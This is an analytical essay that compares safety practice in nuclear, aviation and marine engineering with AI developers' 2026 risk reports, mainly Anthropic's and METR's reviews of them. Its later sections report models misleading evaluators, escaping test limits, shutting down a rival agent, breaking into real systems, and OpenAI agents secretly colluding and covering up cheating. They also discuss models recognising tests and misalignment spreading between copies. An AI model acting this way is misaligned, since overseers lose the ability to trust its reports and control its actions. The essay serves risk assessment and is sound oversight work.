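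A defender could add a tie-breaker that favours the less risky of two otherwise equal options. This gives the right answer about the paint unless the safer one costs more. Even a £1 difference means the options are no longer tied, so someone following the rule would buy the cheaper paint. With a threshold of 1 in a million, an operator following the rule would also save £1 rather than remove a 1 in 2 million chance of killing 10,000 people.

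This objection largely does not apply to British nuclear practice. An operator who assumes that a pressure vessel will not burst still has a duty to reduce the risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and so must make cheap improvements to the steel or the inspections.

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, points out that people ignore small risks in everyday decisions, and tries to defend the de minimis principle, which permits ignoring sufficiently small risks, by basing its threshold on abnormality instead of probability. Roughly, an outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, as the collapse of a sound bridge on a calm day would. A particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but its winning would need no special explanation because some ticket had to win.

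This standard is closer to how engineers talk than a number is. The FAA's test for discounting a single failure depends on what knowledgeable people would conclude, and it too excludes probabilities. Under Smith's standard, 1,000 outcomes that would each need a special explanation do not together become normal. That may not solve the splitting problem, because people living near the plant care about the total risk. If 1,000 abnormal weld failures add up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, it hardly helps them that each failure would be surprising. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections to Smith's theory, mostly to its reliance on a threshold at all. Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and suggests ways to modify the theory.

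### Believing and assuming

A driver can reasonably believe that she will get to work without a crash and still wear a seat belt. Evidence about crashes can justify her belief, but whether she should act on it by leaving the belt off also depends on what would happen if she were wrong and how much trouble the belt is. Similarly, an operator who has shown that a failure is very unlikely has justified believing that it will not happen, but has not yet justified building a plant that depends on it not happening.

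An engineer can also assume that a disaster will not happen without fully believing it. When the designers of a reactor decide which pumps to install, they assume that the vessel will hold, while the local authorities prepare to evacuate the area in case it does not. This is consistent because the designers make the assumption only for their own task, and other people can plan on a different assumption.

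Problems arise when people forget that they made an assumption. The aviation industry taught pilots to read signs of a four-engine failure as a faulty instrument. An assumption made for planning had become a belief, and it led pilots to dismiss the evidence that could have corrected it. NASA's managers had a different problem with the booster joints. On paper, they assumed the joints had no backup, but many of them still believed there was one.

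Someone should also be able to withdraw a working assumption, which EDF could no longer do at Flamanville. An operator has a stronger moral case for a temporary assumption with stated conditions for ending it than for one built into the plant's structure.

### Is there really no better option?

The claim that no better option exists is only as good as the search for one. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, describes four principles in common use across engineering, which also make a useful list of places to look:

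- **Inherent safety.** Remove the hazard instead of enclosing it, for example by using fireproof materials or running a chemical reaction at low pressure.
- **Safety reserves.** Make the system stronger than it needs to be. With a safety factor of 2, a bridge can carry twice the greatest load it will meet.
- **Fail-safe design.** Arrange for the system to shut itself down when something goes wrong. Hansson calls this negative feedback and gives the example of a dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep.
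- **Multiple independent barriers.** This is defence in depth, with rescue services as the last layer.

An operator who cannot build a barrier behind a pressure vessel may still be able to use a smaller vessel, thicker steel, or a valve that opens before the pressure gets too high. These measures would not help after a burst, but an operator who has not tried them cannot claim to have run out of options. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, considers removing or reducing the hazard the most robust approach, though he adds that most facilities also need other protections. The operator could also choose not to run the system, or wait until somebody has designed a defence.

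Hansson mainly argues that these practices guard against dangers that probabilities leave out. He uses a standard distinction in decision theory between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Roulette involves risk, while choosing between two dinner parties involves uncertainty. Engineers nearly always face some uncertainty, partly because people respond to new designs in unexpected ways. For example, some drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

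Engineers use safety factors to allow for five problems: heavier loads than expected, weaker material than expected, a flawed theory of how the part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Probabilities can in principle describe loads and materials, but it is much harder to see how a calculation could include the chance that it is itself wrong.

Even for materials, the probabilities are least reliable where they matter most. Suppose that tests on a steel part show an average strength of 100 units with a standard deviation of 15. Engineers might describe this spread with either of two standard curves, the gamma and the lognormal, and ordinary test data often can't tell them which is right:

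| Share of parts weaker than | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 90 units | about 26% | about 26% |
| 50 units | about 21 in a million | about 2.4 in a million |

The curves give similar probabilities for ordinary parts but differ by a factor of nine for very weak ones. An engineer who wanted to show that the chance of a failure was negligible could do so partly by choosing the lognormal curve. Adding strength reduces the chance of failure whichever curve is right.

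Barriers have a similar advantage. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay, and bury them deep in rock. Hansson notes that the whole series of barriers would be unnecessary by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis. But if a canister fails for a reason that nobody included in the calculations, the clay may still hold the waste.

### The unsinkable ship

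The Titanic had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died. Hansson imagines a new ship that really does seem unsinkable, and a cost-benefit analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

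Some invented figures show how much this possibility matters. Suppose that the lifeboats cost $1 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank, and that the analysis gives a 1 in a million chance of its sinking during its working life. The expected number of lives saved is 0.001, so the cost is $1 billion per life. Now suppose that the analysis has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the ship has a 1% chance of sinking. The expected number of lives saved is then about

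$$1{,}000 \times \left(10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 0.01\right) \approx 0.1,$$

and the cost falls to about $10 million per life, which is close to what American regulators are often willing to spend. So Hansson's conclusion does not require anyone to reject cost-benefit analysis. His deeper point is that the two figures of 1% are guesses, and an analyst who leaves them out because they are guesses has in effect set them to zero.

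Defenders of probabilistic design have a good argument too. Hansson quotes an engineer, Zhu, who wrote in 1993 that designing by calculated reliability is in theory much more reasonable than using safety factors, which survive mainly because engineers lack the data to replace them. Parts with the same safety factor can have very different chances of breaking. Suppose two types of part each have an average strength of 200 units and carry a load of 100, so both have a safety factor of 2. Strength is normally distributed in both, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first type and 40 in the second. Breakage is practically impossible in the first type, but about 1 in 160 parts of the second type will break.

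Probabilities also help engineers notice when a safeguard does more harm than good. In 1915 the Eastland, an excursion steamer with a history of leaning dangerously, capsized beside its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. Its owners had recently added lifeboats and rafts, partly because of rules introduced after the Titanic sank, and their weight high on the ship probably contributed to the disaster.

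The two approaches are compatible. Hansson calls probabilistic analysis an important tool and objects only to basing decisions on it alone. An engineer can use probabilities to compare designs and find the weakest part, then keep a reserve or a barrier for whatever the analysis missed. On this premise, discounting a failure is hard to justify if a workable barrier exists, even if the barrier looks unnecessary judging by the probabilities. If nobody knows how to build one, Hansson's argument still supports larger reserves.

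### Which benefits count?

Which benefits count depends on the operator's alternatives. An ocean crossing may be very valuable to 2,000 passengers, but a ship with lifeboats can make the same crossing, so leaving the lifeboats off only saves money and deck space. Large benefits can therefore justify running a system without a backup defence if nobody knows how to build one, but not if the operator could have added one. The same distinction applies to AI developers who appeal to the benefits of their models.

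Suppose that no defence is possible, so the whole benefit counts. If $B$ is the yearly benefit and $H$ is the harm from a disaster, in the same units, the operator breaks even when the yearly probability of disaster is

$$p^* = \frac{B}{H}.$$

A power station that saves ten lives a year by replacing coal would break even at a yearly disaster probability of 1 in 10,000 if the disaster would kill 100,000 people, but only at 1 in a million if it would kill 10 million. The acceptable probability depends on the stakes, which is another reason to distrust a fixed threshold.

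The calculation is useful only to someone who knows $B$, $H$ and $p$ reasonably well, and for new technology, people often know none of them. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) therefore requires only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit, rather than that benefits exceed risks. This requirement reflects the limits of what people know, but it is very easy to meet, because almost every developer can give some reason to expect a benefit. Most of the protection has to come from other conditions. Because the calculation gives only a total, it also doesn't show who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

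### Treating the public as subjects in an experiment

Doctors may not test a new drug on people without telling them. In a textbook first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued that engineers are in a similar position. Nobody knows exactly how a new technology will behave until people use it, so introducing it is a kind of social experiment, and the people affected should give informed consent.

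Engineering courses teach a related duty to provide a "safe exit", since nobody can make a product that never fails. Rohini College of Engineering & Technology's *Testing strategies for safety* requires that the product fail safely, that people can abandon it safely, and that the user can escape from it. Ships need lifeboats for everyone on board, buildings need usable fire escapes, and nuclear plants need realistic plans for evacuating nearby communities.

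A strict duty of this kind would rule out most cases in which engineers discount a failure. Passengers have no exit from an airliner that loses a wing or a helicopter that loses its rotor. The duty is more useful as a reason to look for partial exits, because even a few minutes' warning may save lives when the machine will be lost.

Consent is also difficult to apply. Van de Poel notes that a sunscreen mostly endangers the person who uses it, whereas a reactor meltdown endangers everyone nearby. Nobody can identify and ask all of them, and even if somebody could, each would have a veto over a project that might benefit millions. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group of representatives could consent on behalf of people in a similar position, after the project's sponsors had widely published the information a rational person would need. Van de Poel replies that they do not say whether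 the group has to be unanimous. If it does, any representative can veto the project, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether this is still informed consent. The necessary information may also not exist for a new technology.

Passengers on the Titan submersible signed waivers that mentioned the possibility of death. But OceanGate had misread the data that showed damage to the hull, so it could not have given them an accurate idea of the danger. Consent counts for less if the person asking for it is mistaken about the risk, and an operator that relies on a failure not occurring may be mistaken in this way.

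Van de Poel looks for the principles behind consent instead. He went through three codes for medical research on humans, including the Nuremberg Code, sorted their rules under four principles of medical ethics, and adapted them into sixteen conditions for experimental technology:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor; be able and willing to change or stop; contain risks as far as reasonably possible; scale up deliberately; avoid getting locked in; do not undermine society's resilience |
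| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be just | Protect vulnerable people or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, if that's impossible, compensate for it |

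An operator with no line of protection will struggle to meet several of these conditions. It can still contain a risk "as far as reasonably possible", but if nothing is possible, it can meet this condition by doing very little. Reversibility is harder to satisfy, since nobody can reverse a death or compensate the person who died. Residents can withdraw from the risk of a nearby reactor only by moving house, and if a disaster could reach everyone, nobody can withdraw at all.

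Van de Poel takes the principle of scaling up slowly from the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of piecemeal social change. It works for a sunscreen, because a problem will show up in a few users before most people have bought it, but it offers little protection against a failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

Much of the justification must therefore come from collective approval. An elected government can decide that a town will live with a small risk so that the whole country can have electricity, and can compensate the town in advance with jobs or lower bills. This is a reasonable substitute for individual consent when the government represents the people at risk, but a poor one when the danger crosses a border or falls on people not yet born.

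Van de Poel treats each condition as a real obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, and he expects people to revise the conditions with experience. This flexibility is sensible, but he does not rank the conditions or say how strong the overriding reasons must be. An operator who fails the conditions on reversibility and withdrawal could therefore claim that the benefits outweigh both. The framework would help a critic question that claim, but it gives no definite grounds for rejecting it.

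### Would this forbid bridges and dams?

One objection is that people routinely rely on a failure not happening when they have no defence against it. A suspension bridge has nothing underneath to catch it if its main cable snaps, and a town below a dam has no wall to stop the water if the dam breaks. A rule that required a defence against every failure would forbid suspension bridges and dams above towns.

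The reply refutes an absolute rule, but neither Hansson nor van de Poel proposes one. Hansson treats a bridge's extra strength as a way of dealing with uncertainty in its own right. Van de Poel says that a new bridge of a known design is not experimental, because engineers can judge its risks from experience. Most of his conditions are meant for technology without that experience behind it.

Familiarity is a matter of degree, though. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a chapter in an online textbook, observes that even a new bridge may be experimental to some extent. Engineers knew suspension bridges well, but the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was unusually narrow and flexible. In November 1940, four months after it opened, a moderate wind twisted the deck until it tore apart. The designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds,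 but not for this kind of motion. The bridge had swayed visibly since it opened, and it twisted for about an hour before it fell, so officials had time to close it, and no people died.

Dams are a harder case for anyone defending reliance on a failure not occurring. In 1975 a typhoon brought more rain than the designers of China's Banqiao dam had allowed for. The dam burst during the night, and floods from its collapse and that of other dams in the area killed tens of thousands of people. Communications had broken down in the storm, and many people downstream received no warning. Nobody could have built a second dam to catch the reservoir, but a working alarm and a practised evacuation would have given many of them a chance to escape.

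## Does the evidence on AI models meet the conditions other industries set?

The evidence on AI models mostly does not meet these conditions, at least for severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour unnoticed, which is the failure Anthropic comes closest to discounting. Nuclear and aviation regulators look for a proven design, a familiar way of failing, qualified inspection, tolerance of defects, some warning before failure, separate arguments and a relevant service record. AI developers have some evidence on nearly all of these points. The largest gaps concern how misalignment arises and whether tests would reveal it.

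Anthropic attracts most of the criticism because it publishes an argument detailed enough to criticise. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, finds no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control in the documents published with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI did give more of the relevant evidence.

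### A design that changes every few months

AI models do not have the stable designs that pressure vessels and airliners have. Anthropic finished training three new internal models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The same models feature in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)

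Anthropic still uses a new model's similarity to the last one as part of its argument. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities that dangerous goals were very unlikely. NASA had made the same kind of comparison between the Titan III's joints and the shuttle's. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) questions Anthropic's comparison. METR had seen private information about the training, and thought the changes might be large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists this worry among the limitations of its August *Risk Report*, saying that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

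Anthropic tests every new model, so it doesn't rely only on resemblance to earlier models. But when a developer replaces its models this often, the argument for deploying them has to depend more on tests than it would for a design that had been in use for years.

### No agreed account of how misalignment arises

An engineer who knows the load on a steel part and the size of a crack can estimate how fast the crack will grow, but nobody can yet make an equivalent estimate for a training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes an open question from earlier work on AI safety cases about how far current training methods encourage deceptive behaviour. A developer needs at least a rough answer before it can argue that its training was unlikely to produce a deceptive model.

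Anthropic has a partial substitute. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Anthropic scanned Opus 4.6's practice tasks for any that rewarded seeking power or making large changes to the world. The scan failed to run on 4% of them, so staff did a basic check that these looked no more worrying than the rest. METR found this fairly reassuring. But like checking steel for impurities before forging a vessel, the scan finds only the causes somebody thought to look for. METR also saw some tension between Anthropic's claim that the training gave no significant incentive towards dangerous goals and the misaligned behaviour testers had seen. Without an explanation for that behaviour, METR was unsure how much the tests had missed.

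A model's behaviour can also change after release, as a reactor vessel's steel does. Redwood Research argues that misalignment could appear and spread in service, even if the model was largely benign at first. One copy of the model might adopt a dangerous aim when given an unusually ambitious task, unlike any in its tests. Other copies might then pick up the aim from code they all work on, or from the internet. Redwood's example of spread through the internet is when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. A more capable copy might start running without permission inside the company and tamper with the other copies' instructions, memory files or servers.

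How far the problem spreads depends on how many further copies each affected copy influences. Call the average $r$, and suppose that 10 copies go wrong by themselves. If $r$ is below 1, the spread dies out, and the expected total is

$$10 + 10r + 10r^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-r},$$

which is 20 copies when $r$ is 0.5. If $r$ is 1.2, each round is 20% larger than the last, and the thirtieth round alone would affect more than 2,000 copies. These numbers are invented, but they show what a test before release can miss. Testers who examine copies one at a time may learn how often a copy goes wrong by itself, but they learn nothing about $r$.

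Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term route to consistent misalignment, partly because the model would not have to deceive its testers. But it thinks the risk is still quite low, since current models are unreliable and bad at long, stealthy plans. Of the risk reports it examined, only Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview discussed the problem. Redwood largely agreed with the discussion but complained that the report's overall assessment left the problem out. It wants Anthropic to treat spread between copies as a separate pathway, and to stop assuming that the motives a model starts with will last throughout the deployment.

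### Building a safe system and testing a finished one

Half of what the operator of Sizewell B had to argue was that it had built the vessel well. Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases neglect this half. In the literature they review, the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing dangerous, and argues that it may release the model. Safety engineers, by contrast, start a safety case when development begins and update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one step in showing this.

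For an AI model, those decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues work through the example of knowledge about biological and other weapons. A developer cannot remove all of this knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests will still get through, so the developer adds more training and guardrails. Finally, a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the safety case records each step.

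They also object to how some of these cases connect evidence to claims. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on test results alone, with no argument that those results establish it. This gap matters in practice, as it did at Flamanville, where EDF's test samples failed to establish what they were supposed to show about the real welds.

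The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead, according to Feakins and colleagues. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence throughout development, and that engineers call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety".

Much of this criticism applies more to the 2024 templates than to Anthropic's August report, which includes an argument about how the particular models were trained and describes monitoring during training. The main difficulty would remain even with a fuller record, because a developer could document every decision it made and still not know which ones made misalignment more likely.

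Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on catastrophic risks. They note that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite, and they suggest the ALARP principle eases the problem. But ONR does not let operators use ALARP to complete a case for discounting a failure.

### Tests that a model may recognise

AI developers can imitate the blind trials that reactor inspectors face by training a model to be misaligned and checking whether a separate team detects the misalignment. Anthropic has deliberately trained models to be misaligned and draws only a cautious conclusion from the results.

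Even a good score in such trials might not carry over to a model that can tell when somebody is testing it. A crack reflects ultrasound in the same way whoever is looking, whereas a misaligned model with enough evaluation awareness could behave well until the test is over. Suppose that such a model gives itself away in 10% of the scenarios that it takes to be real, and never in those that it recognises as tests. If it recognised none of them, 1,000 scenarios would almost certainly expose it. If it recognised 99% of them, the chance of exposing it would be

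$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.1)^{1{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

If all the scenarios shared a telltale feature and the model recognised every one, the chance would be zero no matter how many scenarios the testers added.

METR made this its main disagreement with Anthropic in March. Anthropic had relied partly on "honeypots", staged situations in which a misaligned model would be tempted to misbehave, and it generated many of the scenarios afresh so that the model could not learn to expect them. METR thought the model could probably still recognise them as artificial, and that Anthropic had not studied in enough depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR agreed with three of the four main claims in that report. It recorded its view as "uncertain" on the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able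 to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

By August, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". It has also published general advice on safety tests, in which it wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that the company also warned that seemingly minor choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice, can change the results, and that a model which handles a first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

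These tests are still worth having. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 also drew on outside testing, monitoring of early real use, and interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal computations directly. A misaligned model would have had to get past all of these. This inspection may well work, but by nuclear standards it is unqualified, because nobody has measured how often it misses the defect that matters.

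### How much misalignment could a deployment tolerate?

Nobody can calculate a margin for misalignment like the defect size margin that an operator calculates for a reactor vessel. METR complained in March that Anthropic had never said, even roughly, what frequency or kind of misaligned behaviour would indicate dangerous goals. Without such a figure, nobody can judge whether misbehaviour is rare enough, even if Anthropic reports that it is rare.

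Deployments tolerate some misalignment, since models have misbehaved in small ways without causing a disaster, probably mainly because they are not capable enough to do much worse. The margin of safety therefore depends on the gap between what a model can do and what a catastrophe would require, and evidence about that gap has been limited. In March, Anthropic's main evidence on how much Opus 4.6 could do by itself was a small survey of its staff, and METR did not expect the survey to catch dangerous new abilities reliably.

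METR (2026) returned to the survey in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI that automates research. It criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

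The margin also seems to be shrinking. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. METR's own research has shown that people are bad at judging this, so the figure of 12 deserves little weight, although the direction of change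 is easier to believe.

Smaller failures could give warning that the margin is running out. In controlled tests, Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work, tried to get round the limits of the test environment, and shut down a rival agent, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). These tests show that some warnings arrive, but not how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use, because testers designed the situations to bring it out. An AI developer that has not said how much misbehaviour is too much may carry on despite the warnings, as OceanGate did.

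### Arguments with a shared weakness

The four limitations that Anthropic lists in its August report are a good place to look for common causes, because most of them would weaken several of its arguments together:

| Limitation that Anthropic lists | Arguments that would suffer |
|---|---|
| Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes | The good record of earlier models; the alignment tests; the monitoring |
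| Capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale | The good record of earlier models; the claim that models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe |
| Evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes | The alignment tests; the measurements of covert capability |
| Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects | The claim that such misalignment would do little harm; the monitoring |

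The first and third rows could also be true together, if a model were better at concealment than Anthropic thinks.

Claude's role in the checking is another possible common cause of failure. An earlier Claude model did most of the grading in the honeypot tests of Opus 4.6, Claude reviewed the transcripts when Anthropic searched for security incidents, and the August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. If these models shared a flaw that made them overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, several checks could miss it at once. The danger is limited, because a shared flaw would not necessarily lead one model to hide another's misbehaviour, and people check some of the results. But an engineer would not let a gauge certify itself, and would want to know how much evidence remained without the Claude models' judgements.

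### What METR could check

Outside review can provide a separate argument if the reviewers have their own evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments four times in 2026, with very different access:

| Review | What METR could see | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| March: misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, and private answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found several supporting claims weak |
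| May: automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Agreed that the risk was very low; found the report's evidence inadequate |
| October: misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | Affirmed that the risk was low; questioned the method |
| November: automated research, August report | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Agreed that the risk was low; thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

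Only the October review deals with Anthropic's current argument about misalignment, and its reviewers had the least access. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the report. They could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but could not independently check the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. Mowshowitz summarises the result as an affirmation that the risk is low, but that affirmation depends on the same facts as Anthropic's own rating, so it adds less than a second investigation would.

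METR had far better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was still free to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Mother Jones reports other limits on METR's independence. Companies decide how much access to give it. One co-author of the November assessment turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw. Some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no money from AI developers and discloses the terms of its investigations, which makes these problems easier to judge but does not remove them. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access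 similar to that of its employees.

In all four reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised or qualified the argument for it. A nuclear regulator would probably treat the same findings more harshly. At Flamanville, the French authority asked whether EDF had shown that the steam lines would not break, whereas METR mostly considered whether the risk was in fact low. Both questions are reasonable, but a finding that the risk is low does not mean that the developer has met its burden of proof. METR also has no authority to refuse a deployment.

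### The incidents of 2026 as service history

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had access. A fourth break-in, from January, came to light only in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

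The search found the four known incidents again, which was a small test of how well it works. If it catches each incident independently with probability $d$, it catches all four with probability $d^4$. This is 5% when $d$ is about 0.47, so the result shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least about half of such incidents. The four were also similar because they all came from tests built by the same outside partner, and the search might do worse on other kinds of incident.

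The incidents weaken two of Anthropic's claims. Its monitoring argument assumes that staff will learn of a serious attempt in time to act, but the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The incidents also cast doubt on the isolation of its test environments. They do little to weaken the claim that the models have no pervasive hidden misalignment, because attacking what a model believes to be a simulation does not by itself reveal a secret aim. The incidents also did not test the cyber safeguards on released models, which Anthropic had switched off for these evaluations.

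Anthropic went further than this in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reproduces, says the letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has accepted that the company could have handled this better. The configuration mistake explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't settle whether they should have noticed and stopped. The incidents also show that a model can mistake the real world for a test, which may lead it to do real damage. Developers usually worry instead that a model will behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

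OpenAI's most serious incident came in July, when agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents communicated secretly through message boards, violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. The essay, which is sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without volition.

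Mother Jones describes the attack by OpenAI's agents as a display of models' tendency to put a high score ahead of their designers' wishes. That is misalignment in the ordinary sense whether or not the agents had volition, so a safety case does not have to settle that question. The attack weakens any claim that models will respect limits when breaking them would improve their results. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so a developer also cannot treat many copies of a model as independent. But the attack is only indirect evidence about Claude, and it did not show that the agents had long-term aims beyond the evaluation.

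Another failure in 2026 involved a defence, the classifiers (automatic filters) that Anthropic uses to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' traffic, some 133 million chats, for the eleven months to April. This has little to do with misalignment, but it matters to any argument that counts layers of protection. It was a hidden failure of the kind that aviation rules limit. It also supports the view of Feakins and colleagues that the way a company is run matters more as its models become more capable.

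The good part of the service record also matters. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident when METR finished its March review, and METR said it would otherwise have been less confident. Those weeks are decent evidence against frequent, visible failures, but weaker evidence about internal use, where a model may have access to the company's code and servers.

### Replies to the criticism

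Defenders of current practice can argue that the models are not yet able to do the worst things, whatever their aims, and both outside groups largely agree about the models they examined. In March, METR accepted that the limits of Opus 4.6, together with Anthropic's safeguards, made ambitious harmful action very difficult. Redwood accepted that Mythos Preview was not good enough at stealthy long-term planning to spread misalignment without somebody noticing fairly quickly. This inability is probably the best reason to think that recent deployments have been acceptable, but the argument will stop holding once models become capable enough. Redwood expects models to overcome the limitation in stealthy planning soon.

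They can also say that AI developers have lines of protection. Anthropic's August report describes security around the files that contain its models, isolated environments for training and testing, review of code changes, and classifiers that block some actions inside the company. These put Anthropic in a better position than the operator of a reactor whose vessel has burst. It is unclear how much better, because nobody has shown how well the defences would work against a model that had hidden its aims from every test.

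Neither reply supports the claim that the models are aligned. A developer that relies on limited capability and monitoring would do better to say so and focus on measuring both than to ask people to accept that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

A third reply is that small failures let developers learn before a large one happens, as airlines and manufacturers did. Ryan reports that after its incidents, Anthropic hardened its test environments, paused many evaluations that gave models internet access, and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed that access. It also limits some early releases. According to Amodei, the company had Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to selected partners, for cyberdefence, until it had stronger safeguards in June. Developers will have more time to learn in this way if progress is slower than the most worried researchers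 expect. Some sceptics expect slower progress because recent gains have depended on huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue.

Redwood Research doubts that learning from small failures will be enough. It thinks that if models were alike, a developer could reasonably argue that since no earlier model tried to spread misalignment, the next one probably won't either. But the next model is a little more capable, and growing capability is what would make an attempt possible. A developer who repeated the argument for each new model could be right every time until one made the attempt. The developer also can't count on seeing clumsy attempts first, because a misaligned model with no good opportunity might not try at all.

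## Can benefits or competition justify deployment when the case falls short?

A developer whose safety case falls short may still argue that the benefits of deployment outweigh the risk, that rivals would deploy a similar model anyway, or that the world is safer with a careful developer at the frontier. These arguments all have some force, but they are weakest when the developer is relying on its model not being misaligned.

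### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

If a model would speed up the search for a treatment, delaying its deployment can also lead to patients' deaths. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that AI is already helping to find new treatments and defend against cyberattacks, and that it is "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

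Someone who accepts this should still compare deploying now with deploying later, rather than with never deploying. Suppose a model would save $B$ lives a year, a disaster would kill $H$ people, and a delay of $T$ years would lower the chance of disaster from $p_{\text{now}}$ to $p_{\text{later}}$. Waiting saves lives on average if

$$(p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{later}})\,H > B\,T.$$

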